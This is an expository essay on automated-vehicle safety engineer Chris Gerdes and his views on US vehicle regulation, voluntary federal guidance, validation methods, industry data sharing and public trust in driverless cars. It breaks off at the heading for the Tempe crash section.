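# Chris Gerdes on automated vehicle safety regulation and public trust

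## Who Chris Gerdes is and how the United States regulates vehicle safety

Chris Gerdes is a mechanical engineer who has worked since 1992 on automated vehicles, in which software does the driving under at least some conditions. He is professor emeritus at Stanford University and Field Safety Architect at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. In 2016, as an official at the US Department of Transportation, he helped write the first federal policy on automated vehicles. Since then he has spoken and written about how developers should show that their vehicles are safe, what government should require, and why the public might trust the vehicles.

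In his MIT lecture of January 2017, *Chris Gerdes (Stanford) on Technology, Policy and Vehicle Safety*, given the week after he left the department, Gerdes defended voluntary federal guidance as a first step, with binding standards to follow once developers and regulators had learned what good practice was. He also urged companies to share data on rare and dangerous situations. His view on traffic law has changed a good deal since then. In the lecture, he doubted that automated vehicles could keep strictly to the traffic code, because he thought "nobody will want to drive with them" if they did. In *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, he said that an automated vehicle should obey traffic law except where breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision. He argued that people who follow the rules themselves would then have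 nothing to fear from it.

### Career and affiliations

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Gerdes worked on an automated-highway project that used Lincoln Town Cars. He then worked on heavy-truck suspension design at Freightliner and Daimler-Benz before moving to Stanford, where his laboratory built cars that drive at the limit of their tires' grip. By 2017 one of them, an Audi TT named Shelley, could reach about 120 miles an hour on the Thunderhill racetrack with nobody inside. The IndyCar driver J.R. Hildebrand was still about a second faster over an 85-second lap. Gerdes told his MIT audience that the racing served a safety purpose, because he wanted a car that could avoid any accident that physics allowed it to avoid. He returned to this idea in his 2023 account of what an automated vehicle owes to other people on the road.

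Philosophers also worked in the laboratory. Patrick Lin, a philosopher from Cal Poly, told Carrier Management (2015), a trade magazine for insurers, that the industry saw Gerdes as "Switzerland", neutral between the carmakers. The chief executives of General Motors and Ford had just visited him separately on the same day. But Gerdes had a business interest in the field. He had co-founded Peloton Technology, which worked on truck platooning, in which trucks exchange data by radio so that they can follow one another more closely. According to a biography on Government Executive's website, he was Peloton's Principal Scientist until he joined the Department of Transportation.

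He served there as the first Chief Innovation Officer from February 2016 to January 2017, according to the Computer History Museum's *Chris Gerdes*. The post had no fixed daily duties, and most of his work concerned how the department approached innovation in general. He also worked with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that sets vehicle safety standards. Federal News Network's *HHS, DoT making the buzz around innovation a reality* describes him helping NHTSA with guidelines for deploying automated vehicles and with the division of roles among federal, state and local government, so he was one of several contributors to the 2016 policy. In a talk summarized in the Volpe Center's *Government at the Speed of Silicon Valley* (2016), he observed that people who distrust government want more rules, and that more rules leave officials less flexibility.

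In January 2017 the department also made him vice chair of its new Advisory Committee on Automation in Transportation. Mary Barra of General Motors and Eric Garcetti, then mayor of Los Angeles, co-chaired it, and the members included the head of Waymo and independent experts on safety and law. The committee met on January 16. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Advisory Committee on Automation in Transportation Record of Meeting* (2017), Gerdes raises questions about safety, liability and people who drive for a living, and calls for "good data to ground public policy".

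The committee never met again. Donald Trump took office four days later, and in August 2019 The Verge reported that the U.S. Department of Transportation had ended the committee earlier that year without telling several members, including Gerdes. He wrote to the outlet that he had assumed the new administration had chosen not to use it. The department had to renew the committee's charter every two years, so it could easily let the group lapse. Officials said they ended it because they could already hear from interested parties through their work on newer guidance. Cost was unlikely to have been a major reason, since the committee had cost $41,244 in total. Missy Cummings, a Duke University engineer and committee member, called its neglect "egregious" and said that the board had, if anything, favored industry. Henry Claypool, a member who worked on disability policy, was not surprised and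 did not mind the department dealing with companies directly.

Gerdes next took a formal role in industry, joining Ford as a safety advisor in November 2020, according to Ford Authority's *Chris Gerdes Joins Ford Autonomous Vehicles LLC As Safety Advisor* (2020). He was to work with the government affairs, automotive safety and legal teams, and with the engineers of the automated driving system. An undated biography, FAV Summit's *Chris Gerdes*, lists the Ford role as a past one and his current job as Field Safety Architect at Waymo, where he develops methods to find and reduce safety problems in vehicles already in operation. The biography doesn't say when he started at Waymo, but he was still working with Ford in January 2023, so he probably joined Waymo after that.

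These dates affect how much weight to give his statements. He gave both the MIT lecture and, a year later, his Stanford talk, *Ingenuity Derived from Self-Driving Cars* (2018), in his own capacity as a Stanford professor and a co-founder of Peloton. It is unclear from his biographies whether he still held shares in Peloton on either occasion. In the 2023 interview, he was describing research he had done with Ford, which was using it to write requirements for its own vehicles. Having Ford as a client does not make his argument wrong, but it gave him an interest in the subject. He was not speaking for Waymo on any of the three occasions.

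### Standards, self-certification and recalls

Federal regulation of vehicle design goes back to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The year before, Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the car industry for neglecting technology that could protect people in a crash. Gerdes recommended the book to the MIT students partly for its quotations from people in the 1960s who argued that seat belts and collapsible steering wheels were pointless because nobody could survive a collision above 40 or 45 miles an hour. After a public outcry, Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety requirements and created the bureau that became NHTSA in 1970.

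The requirements are federal motor vehicle safety standards. Each sets a binding minimum level of performance and must come with an objective test, so that anyone who runs the test can tell whether a vehicle passes, and two laboratories should get the same result. Under one standard, for example, the steering column may move no more than 127 millimeters back toward the driver when a car hits a fixed barrier at 30 miles an hour.

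No federal agency runs these tests before a car goes on sale. Under a system called self-certification, the manufacturer does whatever testing it considers necessary and then declares that the vehicle complies. The U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* requires the manufacturer to certify this to the distributor or dealer at delivery, and forbids it from doing so if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false. A separate section bars anyone from selling a new vehicle that fails an applicable standard or lacks the certificate.

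Afterward, NHTSA can buy vehicles on the open market and test them against the standards. It can also order a recall when a vehicle presents an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the risk comes from a feature that no standard covers, including equipment that another company adds after the sale. The recall power was the one that mattered for automated driving, because in 2016 no federal standard dealt with automation.

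A company can therefore put a driverless car on the street without government approval, which surprises some people. Suppose it takes a production car that meets every standard and adds sensors and software to drive it. The car still meets the standards for brakes, seat belts and steering columns, and no standard exists for the software, so the company may certify the vehicle and put it on the road. Early in 2016, Volpe, the department's research center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed the standards for obstacles to automated vehicles and found, as Gerdes reported it, "honestly, not much". Some standards refer to a driver. NHTSA dealt with many of these by announcing that "driver" could refer to the self-driving system, an interpretation that was quicker than making a new rule.

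A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals could not meet the standards under any interpretation, because they required both. Its maker had to ask NHTSA for an exemption and show that the vehicle reached an equivalent level of safety in some other way. In 2016, the law limited such an exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year. Gerdes remarked that it can be hard to decide what counts as equivalent. The steering-column test suggests why, since without a column the agency has nothing to measure and has to judge the purpose of the standard instead.

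### What the states control

The states license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic laws and regulate insurance, while the federal government regulates the vehicle itself. This division worked reasonably well when humans did the driving. Driving software falls under both federal and state responsibilities because it is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job.

States were the first to write rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads. Nevada required a company to post a bond and to have already driven 10,000 miles, on the assumption that a developer that could meet these requirements would also have its own reasons to be careful. California issued a testing rule in May 2014. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith highlighted an exchange from the official record in *Something Interesting in California's New Automated Vehicle Testing Rule*. A commenter objected that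 the rule did not say how safe a vehicle must be. The state's motor vehicle department replied that federal vehicle regulation relied on self-certification by manufacturers and that its own rule was consistent with this.

A manufacturer that self-certifies declares that its vehicle passes particular tests, but no federal test measured how well software drives, so the reply relied on a test that did not exist. Smith pointed out that federal self-certification is more definite than California's answer implied, whereas "safety" in recall decisions and product liability suits can be ambiguous. He suggested, without committing himself to the idea, that developers could publish an argument for the safety of their systems and outsiders could examine it. The 2016 federal policy went part of the way toward this. Smith also sat on the advisory committee that Gerdes vice-chaired.

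### Approval before sale

Most other countries use pre-market certification, in which an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. In Europe, this is called type approval. The authority checks a representative vehicle, and the manufacturer may then sell others built to the same design. The United States does much the same for aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft design before an airline can fly passengers in it. US carmakers, however, certify their own vehicles.

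The American system lets new car technology reach the road sooner than pre-market certification would, but it leaves more mistakes to be fixed through recalls after sale. Pre-market certification alone would not have closed the gap that automated vehicles exposed. An approving authority needs requirements to check a vehicle against, and in 2016 NHTSA had none for driving software, so someone would still have had to decide what a safe automated driver does.

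### The federal policy of 2016

The U.S. Department of Transportation published its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* on September 20, 2016. The policy dealt mainly with vehicles that can take full control of the driving in at least some circumstances, which NHTSA's *Fact Sheet Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Overview* calls highly automated vehicles. Portions also applied to driver-assistance systems already on sale.

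The policy had four parts. The first was vehicle performance guidance for manufacturers and other developers, which included a safety assessment covering 15 topics. The second was a model state policy that separated federal responsibilities from state ones, in the hope that laws would be consistent across the country. The third covered NHTSA's existing powers, such as interpretations and exemptions, and how it might use them to bring automated vehicles to market sooner. The fourth considered powers that Congress might add, such as pre-market approval. An appendix set out the Federal Aviation Administration's tools for comparison.

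In its safety assessment, NHTSA asked developers to explain how they had dealt with 15 topics. Three concerned information and security: data recording and sharing, privacy, and cybersecurity. Four concerned the vehicle and the people near it: system safety, the human-machine interface, crashworthiness, and the vehicle's behavior after a crash. Four concerned driving itself: the operational design domain, object and event detection and response, fallback, and validation methods. The other four were consumer education, registration and certification, compliance with federal, state and local law, and ethical considerations.

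The operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which a developer says its system is meant to work. NHTSA let developers define their own domain, as long as they explained how the vehicle would stay inside it. A system could be designed for highways in all weather, or for a shuttle that ran only in daylight in one sunny district of Florida. Developers also had to describe the fallback, which is what the vehicle does to reach a low-risk state when it fails or leaves its domain. Gerdes said that asking the human to take over again might be reasonable in a car that a human normally drives. A vehicle without a steering wheel, or one carrying blind passengers, needs a different fallback.

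NHTSA did not favor any particular method for showing that the system works. A developer could run set maneuvers on a test track, accumulate miles in real traffic, or record situations on the road and simulate thousands of variations of them. The ethics topic included how much room to leave a pedestrian and what the software should do when safety, mobility and the traffic code conflict.

For the assessment, a developer sent NHTSA a letter explaining its approach, though sending one was voluntary. Unlike a federal safety standard, the assessment had no test that a vehicle could fail. NHTSA's recall power applied whether or not the developer sent a letter. METRO Magazine's *U.S. DOT issues policy for testing, deployment of automated vehicles* (2016) contrasted this early contact between agency and developer with the traditional reliance on enforcement after sale.

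The assessment was voluntary, but NHTSA planned eventually to require it at least four months before a developer began testing on public roads, according to Brown's (2016) summary for National Journal. The department opened a 60-day comment period and promised to update the policy every year, though the administration had only four months left in office.

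## 2017: why he wanted guidance before federal standards

In January 2017 Gerdes explained the new policy to an MIT class on deep learning for self-driving cars. He began his case for voluntary guidance with the time it takes to set a federal safety standard. NHTSA must develop a test, propose a rule, take public comment and then issue a final version. Gerdes said this rulemaking process takes at least two years, and realistically about seven. To have a standard ready for the automated vehicles of 2017, NHTSA would have had to start around 2010, and he called writing rules that far ahead "crazy". The guidance, by contrast, went from a one-page outline in February 2016 to publication in September.

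He also thought that nobody yet knew the best way to build an automated vehicle. A standard locks in the good practice of its time. Officials required a steering wheel and pedals, for example, because no one was thinking of cars that drive themselves. A standard for driving software written in 2017 could have obstructed later designs in the same way.

His last reason was that he thought the industry had changed. Nader had blamed the carmakers of 1965 for a failure of imagination rather than of engineering, and Congress responded with a system in which government tells a slack industry what to achieve. Gerdes found it hard to accuse the industry of 2017 of lacking imagination, because carmakers, technology companies and start-ups were all trying out new ideas on the road.

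This is the weakest part of the argument, because an inventive company is under the same funding pressure as any other and can still release a vehicle too early. Philip Koopman (2023), a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for more than 25 years, told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that companies have a "huge incentive to cut corners on safety" when they must reach a milestone to get their next round of funding.

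### From guidance to law

Gerdes presented the guidance as a first stage. Developers would explain how they had dealt with each topic in the safety assessment, and best practices would emerge from those conversations. Some of these practices would eventually become standards and law. He expected companies and universities to do most of this work, with NHTSA learning from them. The U.S. Department of Transportation had listed similar steps in the policy. Besides making the assessment letter mandatory, it would consider registering everyone who tested automated vehicles and writing a new standard for vehicles without human controls.

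The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to the voluntary stage. In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Comment* (2016), acting director Michael Brooks pointed out that nobody would regulate driving software, because the department had declined to do so while urging the states to leave the subject to the federal government. He quoted NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, who had told the Wall Street Journal that one of the agency's biggest fears was that carmakers would exploit the voluntary nature of the guidelines. Brooks also quoted David Strickland, a former head of NHTSA who by then ran an industry group, as saying that firms could decide not to comply "and be within their rights to do so".

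On the same day, three free-market groups made the opposite complaint. In the R Street Institute's *R Street, CEI and TechFreedom ask NHTSA to revise autonomous vehicle guidance* (2016), Ian Adams argued that the guidelines would bring in pre-market approval and delay new technology. NHTSA asked companies for a letter before road testing, but it could not have stopped a vehicle because it disliked the letter, and only Congress could give it that power. Brooks's reading was therefore closer to the legal position, though a cautious company might have treated the request as a requirement.

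The Center for Auto Safety's *comment on AV 3.0* (2018) later challenged the idea that early rules hold back innovation. The Center argued that requirements for cybersecurity, or for reaching a safe state after a failure, affect both hardware and software, and are cheap to meet at the start of a design but very expensive near the end. A developer that has to guess what the government will eventually require may therefore waste money. This is a good reply to part of Gerdes's case, because officials can require a vehicle to stop safely when a sensor fails without knowing the best way to drive through a busy junction. But his point that nobody knew the best practice still held for driving through the junction.

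### How a developer would show that a vehicle is safe

Once a developer had decided on an operational design domain, a way of staying inside it and a fallback, it had to validate the system, or produce evidence that it worked within that domain. Gerdes saw limits in all three validation methods, which were track testing, road testing and simulation.

Engineers can repeat a maneuver as often as they like on a test track, but the track doesn't have the unknowns of real traffic. Driving on public roads exposes a vehicle to those unknowns, but only the local ones. Gerdes doubted that miles driven in Mountain View, California, would reveal much about how a vehicle would behave in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Simulation can cover far more variations of a situation than a vehicle could encounter on the road. But it depends on the situations that someone has recorded or thought of, and he said no finite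 data set would capture every eventuality.

Companies also had different resources. Tesla could run new software silently in its customers' cars and see how it performed on real data before turning it on. A company without such a fleet had to rely more on simulation or a test track.

Machine learning made the problem harder. An engineer can check a hand-written rule against a requirement. Gerdes asked how anyone could set requirements for a system that has learned its behavior, when its developers may not know how it works. He left this to the students as a research question.

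Gerdes gave the example of a developer that wants to drive only on a campus or within a quarter of a square mile. Such a company might run a shuttle on a few campus streets, at low speed, in daylight and dry weather. It might keep the shuttle within these limits with a mapped boundary and a check on light and rain. Passengers may be unable to drive, so the fallback could be to pull out of the traffic lane and stop. The company would then test the shuttle against what happens on those streets, such as students stepping off the curb or a delivery van blocking the way. It would not have to show that the shuttle can join a freeway. Gerdes said that the developer should explain how it handles the eventualities in that quarter of a square mile and had no reason to handle others.

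Even in a small area, the shuttle may have to handle many situations. Under the policy, a vehicle also had to cope with emergency vehicles, temporary work zones and police officers directing traffic, all of which can turn up on a campus. If the company later changed the software so that the shuttle could run at night, NHTSA would expect a new assessment.

### Fixed tests and road testing

One student asked whether the government should create a standard data set that every company would have to test against. Gerdes thought common data sets might become useful once vehicles operated nationwide, but he expected developers to design to the test. He said he could think of 20 tests that an automated vehicle ought to pass, and that people would find ways to pass all 20. That might reassure others, he said, but it "doesn't make me all that much more comfortable" about how the vehicle would handle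 a real situation.

NHTSA had considered the same problem. If a dummy pedestrian always appears at the same spot on a track, a manufacturer can program the car to slow down there without detecting anything. In the policy, the U.S. Department of Transportation proposed varying the test conditions and noted that manufacturers had already gamed fixed tests of vehicle emissions. But tests had to be objective and repeatable, which was an obstacle because nobody can exactly reproduce a busy street. NHTSA believed it already had the power to vary its tests but suggested that Congress confirm that power.

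Gerdes objected to relying on a short, predictable exam, but he had presented the idea of shared international tests to the G7 transport ministers in Japan. Both self-certification and pre-market certification require someone to test the vehicle, so he thought countries could agree on the tests and apply the results under their own laws.

Gerdes wanted companies to test on public roads so they could get real-world data and experience. He also warned that banning automated vehicles from the roads would make it hard for the United States to remain a place where people developed them. Testing on public roads puts some of the risk on people who have not agreed to it, and in 2016 the Center for Auto Safety asked whether companies would use the public as "guinea pigs".

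In January 2019 the Center's executive director, Jason Levine, proposed that road testing continue but that developers have to qualify for it. In Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road*, he recommended approval "gates" like those a pilot or commercial driver must pass to get a license. A developer would apply to operate at a given level of automation, within set areas, speeds and conditions. A panel of outside experts, funded by fees, would examine the developer's test scenarios, the scope of its simulations and its compliance with safety criteria, and decide whether the planned road tests could go ahead.

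Levine's panel would review much the same evidence as Gerdes's safety assessment, but it could refuse permission. Levine's plan also partly avoids the problem of designing to the test, because the experts would review how a developer chose its scenarios. In its 2018 comment, the Center for Auto Safety also cited an option in which an outside tester chooses the track tests. Levine did not supply the "objective safety criteria" that the panel would apply, and Gerdes's doubt about whether anyone knew them applies here too. Even so, a panel could turn down a developer with no credible fallback long before anyone had agreed on a full definition of safe driving.

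### Explaining trade-offs and sharing data

Gerdes wanted developers to be open about choices that affect people outside the vehicle. His example was automatic emergency braking, which carmakers already sold. Most of these systems used different algorithms for people and cars, and braked harder for people because the collision could do far more harm. He considered this an ethical decision, like how much room to leave when passing a cyclist. He thought that if companies discussed such decisions openly, they could arrive at a best practice that other road users would accept as appropriate care.

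The U.S. Department of Transportation warned in the policy that programming can create an ethical rule that nobody intended. It asked developers to make these decisions consciously, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users, but did not say who would settle disagreements among them.

Gerdes also asked companies to share data on edge cases, the strange situations that a vehicle may meet only once in many miles. A neural network learns to handle an extreme situation much more easily if its training data include examples of it. If companies pooled their examples, one company's experience could make every company's cars safer.

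His model was Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a program through which airlines exchange safety information. It began with four airlines and had grown to about 40 by the time of the lecture. The airlines send their data to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers. MITRE removes the airlines' names, so each airline can compare its safety record with the others' without knowing which airline is which. Nobody publishes a ranking or uses the data for enforcement. At first, the organizers also removed details such as the weather and time of day to protect anonymity. As trust grew, they were looking at ways to put these back.

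Car companies had less reason to join such a program. Carrier Management reported in September 2016 that carmakers and technology companies fiercely protected their data. Gerdes, then still in government, acknowledged this and customers' privacy concerns in FedScoop's *DOT needs engineers' help with automated vehicle policy*, and said the airlines' system could not be copied exactly. At MIT he advised starting small, with data that would be valuable to the public and that a company would lose little by sharing. Peloton's trucks, for example, had encountered many places where cell phone towers seemed to interfere with the radio link between vehicles. A map of these places would help policymakers without exposing anything proprietary. He did not suggest starting with all the data Google had collected, because he assumed the price would be "a very big number".

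The comparison with aviation is also limited because airlines share data about aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration has already certified. ASIAS therefore supplements government approval, which automated vehicles did not have in 2017. Anonymous data can also help engineers without helping the public judge a particular company. For that purpose, Koopman wanted mandatory reporting of data including crashes, traffic violations and the miles driven by software, so that outsiders could calculate failure rates. He told Congress that companies had been "as opaque as possible about reliability and safety".

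### Safer than human drivers

Another student asked what would happen if companies chose a level of safety that the public considered too low. Gerdes replied that the assessment letters would at least reveal this, and a discussion could follow. He felt that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers, but found it hard to say whether they should be much safer. People are used to the idea that human error sometimes kills, and they may expect more of a machine, particularly after a crash that looks bad. He also did not think that a fall in the national death toll would mean much to a family that had lost someone to an automated vehicle.

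Gerdes said that human error was the primary factor in 94% of accidents, and he used the figure to argue against training a vehicle only to imitate people. A vehicle trained this way would pick up human mistakes and miss what a machine can do better. He showed the class a video of Marty, his laboratory's self-driving DeLorean, drifting around cones with a precision that the racing driver J.R. Hildebrand said he could not match. The video was good evidence of control over the tires, but it had little bearing on the errors behind the 94% figure, which Gerdes described as mostly failures of perception and judgment.

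The U.S. Department of Transportation used the same number to make a larger claim. In the 2016 policy, it wrote that 94 percent of crashes could be tied to a human choice or error, and that automated vehicles promised to address the "overwhelming majority of crashes". A year later, in *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, it called human error the major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes.

The 94% figure comes from a NHTSA study of the last failure in the chain of events before each crash. A confusing junction or poor lighting may lead a driver to make that last mistake, so the study did not show that the driver was the only cause. Koopman told Congress that the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates serious transport accidents, had refuted the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes.

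Even if the figure were right, it would not show how many crashes automation can prevent, because software makes its own mistakes. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) illustrates this by pointing out that monkeys don't drive drunk either, but nobody would feel safer with one at the wheel. This objection weakens the department's promise more than it weakens Gerdes's narrower point about training data.

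His threshold is also hard to test. According to Brookings, Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022 and 42,795 people died on the roads, or roughly 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause an average of three deaths every 220 million miles or so. If deaths occur independently, the chance of none over that distance is about 5%. A developer would therefore need about 220 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its vehicles killed people less often than human drivers do, and more miles if one person died. No company could drive that far before its first deployment. It would have to rely on data from less serious crashes, simulation and an argument about its design, and Gerdes did not say how much of each would be enough.

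### When a developer ignores the guidance

The assessment letter required little of a developer. For each of the 15 topics, a company official would mark whether the company met the guidance, did not meet it or considered it inapplicable, and then sign. In its paperwork for the White House budget office, NHTSA said it anticipated "minimal information" in the letters. NHTSA (2017) testified to the Pennsylvania Senate that by March 2017 it had clearance to collect the letters and had released templates.

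A developer that sent nothing faced no penalty, only the usual risk of a recall or a lawsuit. Gerdes thought the courts could handle liability much as they had for earlier technologies, since they can already divide responsibility among several parties. Volvo and Google had said they expected to be liable if their vehicles were involved in accidents. But a lawsuit requires an injury, and a recall usually follows evidence of danger on the road. The Center for Auto Safety also doubted that NHTSA could use its recall power well. It described the defects office as critically understaffed and short of software experience, and noted that NHTSA had asked NASA to find out whether software was making Toyotas accelerate suddenly.

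Gerdes gave a good reason to make the letter compulsory. He told the students that any group putting real people at risk with an automated vehicle should already have thought through the 15 points, and that the burden was not "terribly high". If so, requiring the letter would add little work for a responsible developer. The Center for Auto Safety's *Written Comments for 11 6 17 NHTSA AV Listening Session* (2017) urged NHTSA to make its guidance mandatory if it wanted companies to follow it. Such a rule would still take time, but NHTSA could ask companies to explain their approach before it knew the best way to build an automated vehicle.

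The department never got that far under the 2016 policy. The guidance that replaced it in September 2017 was also voluntary. It covered 12 topics, and NHTSA encouraged companies to publish their assessments. By November 2019 only 16 companies had filed one, while 62 had permits to test in California, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agency decries robotic car tests* (2019). A year later the count was 23 out of 66. In FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, an NTSB official named Becic calls some of the reports detailed and technical and others "marketing brochures".

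These numbers are evidence against the process Gerdes had described, in which best practice would emerge from what companies told the government. Most companies did not file reports, and NHTSA did not evaluate the ones it received, which is one reason the NTSB rated their benefit as very limited in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require an assessment from every company testing on public roads and check whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

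Best practice developed largely through engineering standards that the industry wrote for itself. In 2023 Koopman asked Congress to make companies follow several of these, as the department had proposed in late 2020. One was UL 4600, an autonomous vehicle safety standard whose primary author was Koopman himself. Companies would certify their own compliance, as they do for brakes and seat belts. Gerdes had predicted in 2017 that good practice would become law in roughly this way, but he had not said who would bring that about or by when.

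## 2018: public trust, the first deployments and the Tempe crash

On January 23, 2018, eight weeks before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, Stanford published a talk that Gerdes had given to people interested in starting companies. Most of it was about racing and raising money, but one listener asked about public perception. People often fear flying more than driving, although driving kills far more of them, and automated vehicles seemed likely to provoke a similar fear. Gerdes answered that companies should not try to talk the public out of this fear. He thought the perception problem would be much smaller than people expected if manufacturers produced a safe vehicle that behaved well around other people and served most of the population.

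Gerdes compared flying with driving, saying that nobody had died in commercial aviation the year before, while "over 45,000" people had died in cars. The second figure was probably too high. The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on the roads in 2018, and his figure for the previous year was nearly a quarter higher. Driving is far more dangerous than flying by either count.

### Trust through riding

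Gerdes mentioned polls in which 70-odd percent of people had concerns about automated vehicles, and asked what they knew about the vehicles beyond what they had read or seen. People often hesitated to get into his laboratory's cars, but they relaxed after a couple of laps, even in the race cars. He considered this confidence irrational too, because graduate students and a professor had programmed the car, and two safe laps did not mean that the next one would be safe. But he called the effect "helpful" for getting people to want the vehicles.

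In recent polls, people who had ridden in a driverless car were more comfortable with riding in one than people who had not. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Among past riders, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of other people. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. About 72% of past riders said they would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of other people. These percentages are higher partly because they include people who were "somewhat comfortable".

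People who already trust the technology are more likely to book a ride, so the polls don't show how much the ride changed their views. Researchers can better measure that change by questioning the same people before and after. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, took 30 people who had never been in an automated vehicle on a 15-kilometer trip in a driverless taxi in Guangzhou, China. The riders' trust rose by an average of 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 1.13. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), drivers used an automated car in real traffic for the first time, and their average trust score rose from 4.84 to 6.12.

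Both studies support Gerdes's claim that riding builds trust. But the taxi passengers were all between 18 and 36, and two experimenters rode with them. Every trip went smoothly, so the study doesn't show how they would have felt after a frightening ride. Gerdes's remark about the two laps also applies here, because a passenger can learn in 40 minutes whether a car brakes gently but not how often it would kill someone.

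In the Pew survey, only 5% of Americans had taken such a ride, and 71% of all adults said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable doing so. People know more about the technology than they used to. According to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), 58% of consumers correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024. Yet the company's confidence index stayed at its 2025 level of 39 out of 100, two points above 2023, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Trust of Autonomous Cars Not Automatic* (2026). This fits Gerdes's view that riding in the vehicles would build trust more than information would.

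Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and as many wanted to be able to take control of the vehicle if something went wrong. Past riders were just as likely as everyone else to want these things. A good ride may make someone more willing to take another, but it doesn't seem to convince them that the company needs no oversight.

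### Who gets to ride

Gerdes had been telling manufacturers that their first pilot services would set the public's expectations, and that they should think hard about whom those services carried. He was sure accidents would happen, and he thought people would then ask whether the technology was only for a small part of the population, or whether it would soon be available to them or help their aging parents get around. He expected the first services within months or a few years. They would cover a small area, and the company might send a human-driven car in bad weather. Eventually, he thought, shared electric vehicles could bring the cost down to about 10 cents a mile.

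Batur and Pendyala found that by early 2026, 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in an automated vehicle, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The aging parents in Gerdes's example were among those least likely to have used one. In the highest-income households, 12.6% had ridden in one, compared with 3.4% in the lowest-income households. Companies operated in only a few cities, which explains part of the gap but also left retired people in most of the country with no service to try.

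Access may also matter less to people who expect to lose from the technology. UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes a survey from late 2021 in which about 85% of respondents expected automated vehicles to cost jobs in ride-hailing and delivery. More than 46% thought the vehicles would widen the income gap, and about 6% thought they would narrow it. Gerdes told the Stanford audience that automated vehicles would displace many jobs and that he had no answer to the problem.

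None of these surveys tested whether people forgive a crash more readily when they can use the service. The idea is plausible, since drivers accept much danger from cars because they need them, but it doesn't account for people who face the risk without riding. Gerdes pointed out that many people would first encounter an automated vehicle as a pedestrian, cyclist or driver in the next lane. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 22% of adults said they would be comfortable walking or cycling near one.

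### The crosswalk

Gerdes used a crosswalk to show how hard it is to treat these people well. Many automated vehicles sense their surroundings with laser scanners, which record nearby objects in detail but get only a few reflections from distant ones. As one of these vehicles approaches a crosswalk, it detects something that may or may not be a pedestrian. A human driver could tell at once, but the vehicle needs time to identify the object and then has to predict whether the person will step into the road.

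A cautious manufacturer will probably program the vehicle to slow down whenever there might be a pedestrian. This protects the pedestrian but delays the drivers behind, who can't use the extra time for anything else because they still have to drive. Gerdes wanted the manufacturer to ask why its vehicle slowed more than a human would. Human drivers might be going too fast, in which case the caution is justified. Or the vehicle's sensors might work poorly at a distance, in which case their limits are delaying other people.

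Copying human drivers would avoid the delay, but Gerdes said researchers had found that whether drivers slow down or stop varies with the pedestrian's age and race. A system trained to imitate them could learn the same biases. He wanted automated vehicles to do better, but he didn't offer a rule for how much they should slow.

Driving 200 feet at 20 miles an hour instead of 30 takes about two seconds longer. These delays add up across a city, but a vehicle that fails to slow for a real pedestrian can kill someone. Until the sensors improve, a developer has good reason to accept the delays.

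### Deaths as a measure of safety

Gerdes also objected to judging vehicle safety mainly by deaths, because "we have to wait until something horrendous happens" to measure anything. Deaths are also so rare that even a long wait yields little data. In Stanford CIS's *Uber's transparency is key to making self-driving cars safer*, Bryant Walker Smith puts the US average at about one death per 100 million miles.

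At that rate, a developer needs about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its vehicles are no deadlier than average, rather than the 220 million implied by the higher death rate of 2022. The probability of driving *m* miles without a death, at a rate of *r* deaths per mile, is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. With one death, the developer needs about 474 million miles in total, and with two, about 630 million.

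A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 60 years to cover 300 million miles. The developer would also change its software many times during those years, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

An early death is more informative than an early clean record. A fleet with an average death rate would have about a 3% chance of any death in its first 3 million miles. One death would not prove the fleet was worse than average, but would be a good reason to investigate. Smith made a similar judgment about Tempe, calling the crash "not statistically determinative" but "uncomfortably soon".

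Gerdes didn't say in the talk what measure should replace deaths. He said that government and manufacturers were discussing it, and that companies were willing to work together on such questions. But cooperation had risks, since a German agency had recently accused carmakers of acting as a cartel by sharing technical information. One alternative is to count crashes that injure people but kill no one. These happen far more often than fatal crashes, so a developer can compare its rate with that of human drivers much sooner.

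### The Tempe crash

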